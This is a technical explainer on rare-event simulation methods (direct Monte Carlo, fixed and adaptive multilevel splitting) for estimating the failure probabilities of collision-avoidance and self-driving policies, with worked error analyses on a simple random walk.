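# Multilevel splitting, subset simulation and adaptive stress testing of sequential policies

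## Failure probabilities of sequential policies and the cost of direct simulation

Multilevel splitting, subset simulation and adaptive stress testing are computer methods for studying very rare failures. Engineers apply them to policies, which are rules that map what a system has observed to what it does next, such as the software that steers a truck or warns a pilot of another aircraft. These policies are sequential, meaning that they act many times in one encounter and each action changes the situation for the next. A good policy may fail once in a million encounters. Road and flight tests would take too long to measure such a low rate, so engineers use simulation, but simply counting simulated failures soon takes a lot of computation. Reliability engineers know the same difficulty from older problems, and *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) discusses it for buildings in earthquakes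 and aircraft in turbulence.

### The parts of a simulated test

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The policy receives the distance, bearing and relative altitude of the other aircraft and issues advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It doesn't control how the pilots fly, apart from the climb or descent that an advisory orders, so the simulator draws the pilots' own commands at random. These are an acceleration, a vertical rate and a turn rate for each aircraft. Each random input is called a disturbance, and its probability distribution is the disturbance model, which researchers had fitted to radar records of US air traffic.

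The simulator takes the current state (the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft) and a disturbance, and computes the state one second later. A trajectory is the sequence of states from start to end. The failure event is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example with the same parts. It tests the planner of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. The disturbance at each step is an error in the other vehicle's perceived position. The disturbance model is a zero-mean Gaussian whose spread grows with distance. The failure event is a collision.

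The choice of disturbances determines which failures a failure probability can cover. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who obey every advisory after a fixed delay, so an NMAC in their simulator can come only from the way the pilots manoeuvre of their own accord. Warner and colleagues chose the Gaussian to represent the largest error that a sensor within its specification should make, rather than measuring a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Every failure probability depends on a disturbance model, which may be wrong.

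Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the set-up down for the general case. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, and the disturbance $x_t$ comes from a distribution $d(x_t \mid s_t)$, which may depend on that state. The policy sees an observation, acts, and the simulator produces $s_{t+1}$. If the disturbances carry all the randomness, including that of the starting state, then the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ determines the whole trajectory $\tau$. With $F$ for the set of trajectories that end in failure, the failure probability is

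$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau(x_1,\dots,x_T)\in F\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if a trajectory fails and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages it over all disturbance sequences, weighted by their probability under the disturbance model. Fifty one-second steps with three random commands per step for each of two pilots require 300 random numbers, so the space of sequences for one aircraft encounter can have up to 300 dimensions. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a realistic simulator.

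### Three questions about failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. Falsification looks for any disturbance sequence that makes the policy fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest likelihood $\prod_t d(x_t \mid s_t)$. Failure probability estimation computes $p$.

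For many policies, a failure almost certainly exists. Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No policy could avoid that collision, and an engineer learns little from finding it. Gaussian sensor noise has no upper limit, so some run of errors large enough to mislead the truck almost certainly exists too. This is why likelihood matters. But the likelihood of the worst path is a poor guide to $p$, because a policy can fail in many ways, each improbable. With continuous disturbances, the likelihood is also a density rather than a probability, so it can rank two failing paths but cannot be read as "one in so many encounters".

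The confusion matters most when a search finds no failure. Corso and colleagues mention that engineers call a system safe either because adequate exploration has found no failure or because the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) repeats both grounds for ship control systems and adds that falsification does not formally prove correctness. But an adversarial search may find nothing because the policy is safe or because the search was poor, and its record contains no number that distinguishes the two cases. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. If the runs are independent draws from the disturbance model, this question has an exact answer, which follows from the error analysis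 of direct simulation, the simplest method.

### The error of direct simulation

Direct simulation, also called crude Monte Carlo, runs $N$ independent trajectories under the disturbance model and divides the number of failures by $N$. Each trajectory contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. The average of $N$ independent trajectories has the variance $p(1-p)/N$. Taking the square root and dividing by the true value gives the relative error:

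$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Dividing the error by $p$ is necessary because, when $p$ is tiny, even a poor estimate can have a small absolute error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) illustrates this with an estimate of zero, the most likely result of direct simulation when $p$ is very small. Suppose $p = 10^{-6}$ and an engineer runs 100,000 trajectories. The estimate is zero about nine times in ten, and otherwise it is at least $10^{-5}$, ten times the true value.

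The quantity $Np$ under the root is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about a hundred observed failures, whatever $p$ is. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that means $10^8$ trajectories. Delecki and colleagues say that billions of samples are needed when $p$ is near $10^{-9}$, and a 10% error there would require $10^{11}$.

The only weakness of direct simulation is the number of runs it needs. Beck and Zuev point out that its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions or on the shape of the failure region. Failures scattered across unrelated parts of the space do not make the estimate less accurate. The method needs no measure of how close a trajectory came to failing, and its estimate is unbiased for every $N$.

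How much that weakness matters depends on the simulator. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 truck episodes by direct simulation in 26 hours and 14 minutes, or about 47 seconds each, and saw no collision. At that speed, $10^8$ episodes would take one machine about 150 years. Parallel machines would shorten the wait, but the total would still be 1.3 million machine-hours, which would cost about 1.6 million dollars at Warner and colleagues' figure of 1.20 dollars an hour for a cloud processor. A large company could pay that once, but it would have to pay again for every change to the planner and for every other traffic scenario.

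### A record without failures

Zero failures in 2,000 episodes is still information. If the failure probability is $p$, then $N$ independent runs all end safely with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the true failure probability were higher than $3/N$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs would be less than 5%, so $3/N$ is a 95% upper confidence bound. A Bayesian analysis gives nearly the same bound. Beck and Zuev show that a uniform prior on $p$ becomes a beta distribution after updating on the data, and after $N$ runs without a failure, 95% of its mass lies below about $3/N$. For the truck, a day of simulation without a collision gives a bound of 0.0015, or one collision in about 670 cut-ins, even if the planner's true collision probability is much lower.

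The table compares the computation needed to estimate a failure probability with the computation needed to bound it. The times assume one machine running at the speed of the truck simulator.

| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% relative error | Time at 47 s per run | Clean runs for a 95% bound at this value | Time at 47 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^6$ | 1.5 years | 30,000 | 16 days |
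| $10^{-6}$ | $10^8$ | 150 years | 3 million | 4.5 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{11}$ | 150,000 years | 3 billion | 4,500 years |

Bounding the failure probability takes about a thirtieth as many runs as estimating it, but only if the policy is much better than the bound requires. If the target is $10^{-6}$ and the true probability is half that, three million runs have only a 22% chance of containing no failures, so an engineer who planned for none will usually see at least one. With a true probability of $10^{-7}$, the chance rises to 74%. The rule also applies only if the engineer fixed $N$ in advance and left the policy unchanged. If the engineer repairs the policy after a failure, the count must restart at zero because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

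### The danger walk

We can check methods on a small example whose failure probability is known. An encounter has a danger level between 0 and 20 and starts at level 1. At each step a random draw, called the disturbance, raises the level by one with probability 1/3 or lowers it by one with probability 2/3. We can think of the downward drift as the policy under test pulling the situation back towards safety. The encounter ends safely at level 0 and in failure at level 20.

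Let $h(i)$ be the probability of failure from level $i$. The two ends are known: $h(0)=0$ and $h(20)=1$. Everywhere between them the next step leads up or down, so

$$h(i) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,h(i+1) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,h(i-1).$$

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives $h(i+1)-h(i) = 2\,[h(i)-h(i-1)]$. Each gap between neighbouring levels is twice the gap below it. If the lowest gap, $h(1)-h(0)$, equals $c$, the gaps are $c, 2c, 4c$ and so on, and adding up the first $i$ of them yields $h(i) = c\,(2^i-1)$. The condition $h(20)=1$ then fixes $c = 1/(2^{20}-1)$. The walk starts at level 1, where $h(1)=c$, so its failure probability is

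$$p = \frac{1}{2^{20}-1} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}575} \approx 9.5\times 10^{-7}.$$

The probability of failure is about one in a thousand at level 10, halfway up, and almost exactly one half at level 19, one step from the end.

The walk also shows that the most likely failing path can be far less probable than failure itself. That path is a straight climb of nineteen rises in a row, with probability $(1/3)^{19}$, or about $8.6\times10^{-10}$. This is roughly 1/1,100 of $p$, so an analyst who took it for the system's failure probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of about a thousand. Eighteen other paths slip back exactly once on the way up. Each is less than a quarter as likely as the straight climb, but together they are four times as likely. Paths with more slips account for most of $p$.

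A sample of a million trajectories of the walk has about a 39% chance of containing no failures, and estimating the failure probability with a 10% relative error takes about 105 million trajectories. Direct simulation is still practical here. The average trajectory lasts about three steps, so an ordinary computer can simulate 105 million of them in well under a minute.

### When direct simulation is enough

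Whether direct simulation is feasible thus depends on the time per run multiplied by $100/p$. Morio and Balesdent (2015), in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities in Complex Aerospace and Other Systems*, call a probability rare if it is $10^{-4}$ or lower, while Beck and Zuev start at about $10^{-3}$. Near $10^{-4}$, a 10% error requires a million runs, which a fast simulator can complete. For example, Lee and colleagues cite direct simulations of the collision avoidance system ACAS X with millions of encounters and NMAC probabilities of a few in ten thousand. For the truck simulator, a million runs would take a year and a half of machine time, which a team could spread over a few hundred machines. Where direct simulation is feasible, there is little reason to use another method, since no other method has an error that is so easy to state.

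Direct simulation is impractical for routine use when the failure probability is one in a million and each run takes a minute. Engineers have responded with multilevel splitting and its close relative, subset simulation, which still estimate the failure probability, and with adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure instead.

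## Multilevel splitting with levels fixed in advance

Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. It runs trajectories until some are partway to failure, then copies those and continues each copy separately. Most of the computation therefore goes into trajectories that are already dangerous. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 for particles passing through nuclear shielding and credited it to von Neumann, as Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021) recount in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*. Hardly any particles get through a thick shield, so Kahn and Harris split a simulated particle in two whenever it entered a more important region and gave each copy half the original weight.

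Other fields later rediscovered the method. A well-known version, RESTART, came in 1991 from telecommunications, where engineers wanted to estimate the probability that a network loses a data packet. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1996) reports that standards of the time allowed a loss probability of at most one in a billion. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), by the same group, works out how many copies make the method efficient.

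### The product formula and the algorithm

Splitting needs a score function, which gives each state a number for how close it is to failure. For two aircraft, an engineer could divide the horizontal distance between them by 500 feet and the vertical distance by 100 feet, and take the larger result. The danger grows as this number falls, and at 1 the aircraft have an NMAC. A level is a threshold on the score. The levels here might be 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

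Let $A_k$ be the event that a trajectory reaches level $k$ before the encounter ends, and let the last level, $m$, be the failure itself. A trajectory cannot reach a level without having reached or jumped over all the earlier ones, so

$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m\mid A_{m-1}).$$

Six factors of 1/10 make one in a million, and direct simulation can estimate a probability of 1/10 with a few thousand runs. The difficulty is to start those runs in the right place. The second factor, for example, requires trajectories that have just reached level 1, in the proportions in which the disturbance model would produce them. Splitting gets them from the previous stage:

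1. Run $N$ trajectories from the start of the encounter until each one reaches level 1 or ends safely.
2. Save the simulator state of each trajectory that reached the level, at the moment of crossing, and record the fraction that did.
3. Draw $N$ of the saved states at random, with replacement, so that most survivors appear several times.
4. Continue each of these $N$ particles with new disturbances until it reaches the next level or ends safely.
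5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last level and multiply the recorded fractions.

If no particle reaches the next level, the algorithm stops and returns zero. This version is called fixed effort because every stage runs the same number of trajectories. An older version makes a fixed number of copies, $R$, of every survivor. Its estimate is the number of trajectories that end in failure divided by the number that would have done so if every trajectory had reached the next level at every stage.

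### Checkpoints and fresh disturbances

Each copy must draw its own disturbances after the crossing, from the unchanged disturbance model. The disturbances determine the whole trajectory, so sixteen copies that received the same ones would follow the same path and contain no more information than one. This can easily happen by mistake in software, because a complete snapshot of a simulator usually includes the state of its random number generator, and the copies will be identical unless the program reseeds the generator for each one.

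López and Azarbahram (2026) list two requirements for the simulator in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*. It must be able to stop partway through a run and resume from there, and to continue with random inputs that are independent of the past and of the other copies. They consider both requirements mild, and for most network simulators they are. A simulator that contains a commercial policy may be harder to handle, because the saved state, or checkpoint, must include everything that affects the future. For an aircraft encounter, that means positions and speeds, the advisory now in force, the seconds left before the pilot responds, and anything the collision avoidance software has stored from earlier measurements. If the checkpoint leaves out the software's memory, the copies continue from a situation that never occurred, and the error is not visible in the output.

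If the software cannot save its memory, an engineer can store the disturbances up to the crossing and replay them from the start of the encounter. Replay reproduces the state exactly if the simulator is deterministic, but it takes time. An episode of the truck simulator takes 47 seconds, so a copy made halfway through would need more than 20 seconds of replay before it produced anything new.

### Five levels on the danger walk

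The danger walk shows what the method gains. Its score is the danger level itself, and the levels for splitting can be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The argument that gave the failure probability also gives the probability of climbing from level $a$ to level $b$ before falling to 0, which is $(2^a-1)/(2^b-1)$. The five conditional probabilities are then

$$\frac{1}{15},\quad \frac{15}{255}=\frac{1}{17},\quad \frac{255}{4095}\approx\frac{1}{16.06},\quad \frac{4095}{65535}\approx\frac{1}{16.004},\quad \frac{65535}{1048575}\approx\frac{1}{16.000}.$$

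Their product is exactly 1/1,048,575.

Each stage is a small direct simulation, so a stage with $N$ trajectories has a squared relative error of $(1-p_k)/(Np_k)$. When independent estimates with small errors are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add up:

$$\text{(relative error)}^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k} = \frac{14+16+15.06+15.00+15.00}{1000} \approx 0.075.$$

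With 1,000 trajectories per stage the relative error is about 27%. Direct simulation needs about 14 million trajectories for the same accuracy.

Comparing 5,000 runs with 14 million overstates the advantage of splitting, however, because the runs differ in length. A trajectory that starts at level 1 lasts three steps on average, while one that starts at level 16 lasts about 44, most of them spent falling back to 0. In total, splitting takes about 112,000 simulation steps and direct simulation takes 42 million, so splitting reduces the work by a factor of about 375, rather than the 2,800 obtained by counting runs.

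Abandoning trajectories that have fallen far back saves more computation, but it biases the estimate downward, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Glasserman and colleagues calculated the effect in 1996 on a queue that behaves exactly like the danger walk, with a level at every step up to 20. If the program abandons a trajectory once it has dropped five levels below its starting point, the estimate is 19% too low on average. With a limit of ten levels, it is only 0.4% too low. For a real policy, nobody knows the size of this bias in advance.

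### Why the estimate is unbiased

The splitting estimate is correct on average for any number of particles and any choice of levels. To see why, let $h(s)$ be the probability of failure from simulator state $s$. After each stage, multiply the fractions recorded so far by the average of $h$ over the saved states. Before the first stage, this product is $p$.

A particle that starts a stage in state $s$ must reach the next level before it can fail. The average of $h$ over the states in which it might arrive, counting zero if it ends safely, is therefore $h(s)$. Drawing the starting states at random from the survivors also leaves the average of $h$ unchanged in expectation, so the quantity has the same expected value at every stage. After the last stage, every saved state is a failure, where $h=1$, so the quantity equals the estimate and its expected value is $p$. Hodgson and colleagues credit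 the rigorous proof to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who covered both versions of the algorithm and repaired a gap in an earlier argument.

The proof assumes that the simulator moves in discrete steps. Hodgson and colleagues warn that when the real process is continuous, a program that checks the score once a second can miss a brief crossing between checks. This matters for a 500-foot limit, because two aircraft on opposite courses can close several hundred feet in a second. Direct simulation with the same time step can also miss these crossings.

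An unbiased estimator can still give poor estimates if the levels are badly placed. If an engineer puts the five levels of the danger walk at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, the last stage has a success probability of about 1/4,100. With 1,000 trajectories per stage, nearly four in five runs of the algorithm then return zero, and most of the others return about four times the true value or more. The relative error is about 200%.

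### Spacing the levels

The levels in that example fail because they leave nearly all the difficulty to one stage. For a fixed number of stages whose conditional probabilities $p_k$ multiply to $p$, the error formula gives its smallest value when the sum of the terms $1/p_k$ is smallest. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this happens when all the $p_k$ are equal. Glasserman and colleagues reached the same result in 1996 for the version with a fixed number of copies, taking into account the computation the copies require.

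The table applies the error formula and the average length of a trajectory to several choices of levels on the danger walk.

| Levels | Trajectories per stage for a 10% relative error | Simulation steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 only (direct simulation) | 105 million | 315 million |
| 10, 20 | 205,000 | 6.7 million |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 | 412,000 | 20 million |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 7,500 | 840,000 |
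| every level from 2 to 20 | 2,100 | 530,000 |

Two well-placed levels need a third as many steps as five badly placed ones. Beyond five equal stages the gain is small, and it may disappear in practice because every additional level means more saving and copying. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest variance that splitting can reach with many particles, however many levels it uses. This variance corresponds to a relative error of $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/N}$, or about 12% for the danger walk with 1,000 particles. For direct simulation, $1/p$ replaces $\ln(1/p)$ in this formula, so the advantage of splitting grows as failures become rarer.

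The danger walk is an easy case because a trajectory can enter level 8 in only one way. Two aircraft can reach the same score while closing fast or while flying almost parallel, and their chances of a collision differ greatly between the two cases. Glasserman and colleagues showed in 1996, for two stages, that such variation adds a term proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(P_2)/p_2^2$ to the squared relative error, where $P_2$ is the success probability from the state in which a trajectory entered the level and $p_2$ is its average. Making more copies of the same survivors hardly reduces this term, because copies of a survivor share its entry state. Reducing it requires more survivors or a score that better reflects the danger.

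The simple error formula leaves this term out, so it can greatly understate the error for a real simulator. It is safer to estimate the error from the spread of results across several independent runs of the whole algorithm. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) cites a theorem that these results are approximately normally distributed when there are enough particles, so the usual confidence interval applies.

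### Too few copies or too many

Another problem with making a fixed number of copies is that the population can shrink or grow from stage to stage. If each survivor gets $R$ copies and each copy reaches the next level with probability $p_k$, the population is multiplied on average by $Rp_k$. On the danger walk, 1,000 starting trajectories produce about 67 survivors at level 4. With 16 copies each, the number of survivors stays between 60 and 70 up to level 20. With 8 copies, it roughly halves at each stage, and only about four trajectories fail. With 32 copies, it doubles, and the final stage alone requires 16,000 trajectories.

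These errors compound with every level, so a method with twenty levels is much more sensitive than one with five. Glasserman and colleagues showed this in 1999 on a queueing network with twenty levels, where the probability of overflow was $2.0\times10^{-15}$ and the best number of copies was about 5.4. Each experiment had about 500 seconds of computing time. With five copies, the estimate had a reported relative error of 6%. With three, most populations died out and the error was 182%. With nine copies, the error was 113%, because the copies multiplied so fast that there was time for only a few independent starts. Even eight copies allowed only 1,150 starting trajectories, compared with 490,000 for five.

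Even rounding the number of copies can make the trajectories die out. In another of their experiments, with forty levels, the best number was 2.33 copies per survivor. When they rounded it down to 2, an average of only 0.001 trajectories reached the top for each one that started. They instead made three copies of a randomly chosen third of the survivors and two copies of the rest, which reduced the relative error from 20% to 6%.

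Fixed effort avoids explosion because every stage runs $N$ particles, but extinction can still occur when $N$ is small. On the danger walk, about four in five runs with 20 particles per stage end with an estimate of zero. With 1,000 particles per stage, extinction almost never happens.

### Fixed levels in the 2026 work on network resilience

An engineer who fixes the levels in advance usually doesn't know the conditional probabilities, even roughly, and so can't choose levels that make them equal. Fixed levels still have an advantage when the levels themselves mean something, which is why López (2026) chose them in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*. (Sequential Monte Carlo is the wider family of particle methods that includes fixed-effort splitting.) The paper simulates a wireless network under stress. A failure occurs when the delay stays above a critical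 limit, 100 milliseconds in the baseline case, for five seconds.

López's score is the sum of two fractions, the delay as a fraction of the limit, capped at 1, and the fraction of the five seconds that has already passed. The levels are 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2. A score of 1 marks the start of a critical delay, 1.5 is halfway to the recovery deadline, and 2 is the failure. Each conditional probability therefore measures something a network operator might want to know, such as how often a critical delay lasts at least half the permitted time. The operator can also use these probabilities to compare recovery policies stage by stage, provided that the levels are the same for all of them. The saved checkpoints help with this comparison because each candidate policy can start from the same near-critical states.

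Levels fixed in advance may have very unequal probabilities. López compensates by running each stage until it has a minimum number of successes and a minimum number of attempts, unless the total budget runs out first. *Particle filters* (2013) describes a similar rule, proposed by Amrein and Künsch in 2011, that runs each stage until a fixed number of trajectories succeed. Stopping on a success makes the measured fraction of successes slightly too high on average. López and Azarbahram put the relative bias of a stage at about $(1-p_k)/S$, where $S$ is the required number of successes. With four stages and 100 successes per stage, the estimated failure probability is on average at most about 4% too high. This bias is small compared with the random error, and it errs towards caution.

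In López's experiment, each method was limited to five million simulation steps. Direct simulation could run only about 4,170 trajectories within that limit, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate was $2.4\times10^{-4}$. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower. Direct simulation cannot confirm values that small within the same limit, so the comparison shows more about how small a probability splitting can estimate than about how accurate its estimates are.

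For a driving or flying policy, natural phases of this kind may not exist, or one may be so hard to reach that the particles die out. The levels can instead be set from the particles' scores. For large samples, this gives the same variance as the best fixed levels, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

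## Multilevel splitting with levels set by the sample

Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) sets its levels during the run. It runs every trajectory to the end of the encounter, ranks the trajectories by the highest score each one reached, and replaces the lowest-scoring ones with new branches of the others. The discarded scores become the levels, so an engineer chooses only the score function, the number of particles and how many to discard at a time. Cérou and Guyader published the method in 2007. Other methods from that decade also compute levels during the run, and *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) lists subset simulation among them.

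### The algorithm

The score must rise with danger. For two aircraft, that means putting a minus sign in front of the scaled distance from the previous section. With $N$ particles, of which the lowest $k$ go in each round, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run $N$ trajectories to the end of the encounter and give each one the highest score it reached at any step.
2. Take the $k$-th lowest of these scores as the current level. If it has reached the failure score, stop.
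3. Discard every trajectory whose score is not above the level.
4. For each discarded trajectory, pick a survivor at random and copy it up to and including its first state above the level.
5. Continue the copy from that state with new disturbances until the encounter ends, and record its highest score.
6. Return to step 2.

A round normally discards $k$ of the $N$ particles, so $1-k/N$ estimates the probability that a trajectory above the previous level also passes the new one. After $K$ rounds the estimate is

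$$\hat p = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{K}\frac{N_F}{N},$$

where $N_F$ is the number of particles that have failed when the algorithm stops.

The last factor corrects for particles that have not failed by the end. If $k$ is larger than 1, up to $k-1$ particles may still be below the failure score, and a particle may also reach the top score without failing. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, require only that every failure has a score above the final threshold, so a particle above the threshold need not have failed. An engineer could therefore score two aircraft by horizontal distance alone and let the last factor remove the pairs that passed at different altitudes. In one of the paper's runs, all 20 particles passed the threshold but only six had reached the target, so the factor was 0.3.

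Adaptive splitting requires more of the simulator because the branch points aren't known in advance. The program must save the state every time a trajectory reaches a new highest score, or else recover it by replaying stored disturbances.

### The number of rounds and the error

The case $k=1$ has an exact theory under two assumptions. A trajectory's highest score must have a continuous distribution, so that no two particles tie, and each replacement must be an independent draw from the trajectories that pass the current level. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) reduces every problem of this kind to a single one by rescaling the score.

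Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the highest score of a trajectory exceeds $x$. Replacing each score $x$ by $y=-\ln G(x)$ preserves the ranking, but $y$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure begins at $y=-\ln p$. The lowest of $N$ such values is exponential with mean $1/N$. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the distances by which the survivors and the replacement exceed this lowest value are again exponential with mean 1. Every round therefore raises the level by an independent exponential amount with mean $1/N$. These steps form a Poisson process, so the number of rounds $K$ needed to get past $-\ln p$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $-N\ln p$.

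The mean and variance of the estimate follow from the standard formula $\mathbb{E}[a^K]=e^{\lambda(a-1)}$ for a Poisson variable with mean $\lambda$. With $a=1-1/N$ and $\lambda=-N\ln p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=e^{\ln p}=p,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=p^{-1/N}-1\approx\frac{-\ln p}{N}.$$

The estimate is unbiased for any number of particles. Its relative error is $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/N}$, which Bernard and colleagues give as the lowest that splitting can reach, and the method achieves this without levels chosen in advance. Because the distribution of $K$ has a known form, a single run also yields a confidence interval.

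The danger walk has a failure probability of $9.5\times10^{-7}$, so $-\ln p$ is 13.86. A run with 1,000 particles then takes about 13,900 rounds, each with one partial trajectory, and has a relative error of 12%. On the truck simulator, with a failure probability of one in a million, a run would take about 14,800 episodes, or roughly eight days on one machine, even if it replayed every branch from the start. Direct simulation would need more than a century for the same accuracy.

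Those eight days are a best case, because the second assumption rarely holds. A copy shares its parent's state at the branching point, so copies are independent draws only if the score alone determines the chance of climbing further. The score does this on the danger walk, and also in continuous time if it is the committor, the probability of failure given the present state. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, call the committor the optimal score for AMS. Other scores usually give a larger error. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that the estimate can converge much more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ even in systems with two degrees of freedom.

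### Why adaptive levels leave the estimate unbiased

Choosing the levels from the same trajectories that supply the estimate does not bias it. Suppose a program raises a threshold slowly and reads each trajectory only up to its first state above the threshold. When $k$ trajectories have ended without passing the threshold, its current value becomes the next level. The program has not yet read the survivors' later steps, so those steps are still distributed like new draws from the disturbance model. The argument for fixed levels, which used the average failure probability of the particles from stage to stage, then applies to every round.

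Bréhier and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof in 2015. The proof holds for any score function and any values of $N$ and $k$, and it needs neither of the two ideal assumptions. Its main condition is that the choice of a level may use only what the trajectories did up to that level. The rule for ties is part of that condition.

### Ties on the danger walk

On the danger walk the scores are whole numbers, so ties are unavoidable. Two in three trajectories step down to 0 on their first move, so they score 1, the level at which they started. About 667 of 1,000 particles therefore share the lowest score. Even with $k=1$, the algorithm must discard all of them and multiply the estimate by the fraction that remains, about 0.333, instead of by 0.999. The copies start at danger level 2, the first state above the discarded score. The next round removes every particle with a score of 2, and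 so on up to 19.

The run ends after 19 rounds and about 9,800 replacements, with a relative error of 14%. With this rule, AMS on the danger walk is the same procedure as splitting with a fixed level at every step from 2 to 20, and requires the same amount of computation. Bréhier and colleagues describe this equivalence for any score with finitely many values.

Suppose a program discards one particle at a time and lets each copy start from the first state *at* the discarded score instead of above it. A replacement for a particle with score 1 then starts at danger level 1 and has a 2/3 chance of scoring 1 again. Removing all the particles with that score takes about 2,000 rounds. The program multiplies its estimate by 0.999 each round, which gives a factor of 0.135 instead of the correct 1/3. The same error occurs at every level, so the final estimate is about $1.1\times10^{-9}$, some 850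 times too low. Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, and the policy would look far safer than it is.

Bréhier and colleagues measured such errors on a random walk with downward drift and Gaussian steps, whose failure probability was $1.2\times10^{-10}$. With the correct rule, the average over six million runs agreed with this value for every number of particles from 10 to 200. With 100 particles, two faulty treatments of ties gave averages of $6\times10^{-11}$ and $1.4\times10^{-12}$, half and about a hundredth of the true value. They confirmed the correct rule against 600 million direct simulations for a less rare failure, with a probability of $3.6\times10^{-4}$.

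Ties aren't limited to whole-number scores, since the scores in that experiment were continuous. Trajectories that begin in the same state and never become more dangerous all share that state's score. A copy also ties with its parent if it branches at the parent's highest-scoring point and then only moves away from failure, because both then have the same maximum. Bréhier and colleagues chose a large time step to make ties frequent, and the bias of the faulty versions disappears as the step shrinks. The time step in an aircraft simulator that advances one second at a time may be large enough for the bias to matter.

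If every particle has the same score and none has failed, the algorithm has no survivor to copy and returns zero. On the danger walk with 20 particles, this happens in about one run in 3,000, compared with about four runs in five for the five fixed levels of the previous section. Bréhier and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids ties when scores are continuous. It copies the parent only up to the last state before the crossing and redraws the next step until that step lands above the level. The redrawing requires extra simulation, and it would not help on the danger walk, where every crossing of a level leads to the same state.

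### Parallel computation

With $k=1$ and continuous scores, each round simulates a single trajectory, so extra machines go unused. To use them, an engineer can discard more particles per round and simulate their replacements in parallel, or run the whole algorithm several times in parallel with fewer particles and average the results. The average is unbiased because each run's estimate is unbiased for any number of particles.

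The table compares these arrangements for estimating the failure probability of the danger walk, assuming continuous scores and independent replacements. For $k$ above 1, it uses the error formula for equally spaced fixed levels, which also holds for adaptive levels in large samples. The replacements are in addition to 1,000 initial trajectories in every row.

| Arrangement | Rounds one after another | Replacements in total | Relative error |
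|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, $N=1{,}000$, $k=1$ | 13,900 | 13,900 | 11.8% |
| 1 run, $N=1{,}000$, $k=100$ | 132 | 13,200 | 12.1% |
| 1 run, $N=1{,}000$, $k=500$ | 20 | 10,000 | 14.1% |
| 10 runs, $N=100$, $k=1$ | 1,390 | 13,900 | 12.2% |
| 100 runs, $N=10$, $k=1$ | 139 | 13,900 | 17.3% |

In 2014 Bréhier and colleagues proved that $k=1$ is the most efficient choice when there are many particles, but the table shows that discarding 100 particles at a time hardly changes the error and cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 100. On 100 machines, the truck simulator would finish such a run in about two hours.

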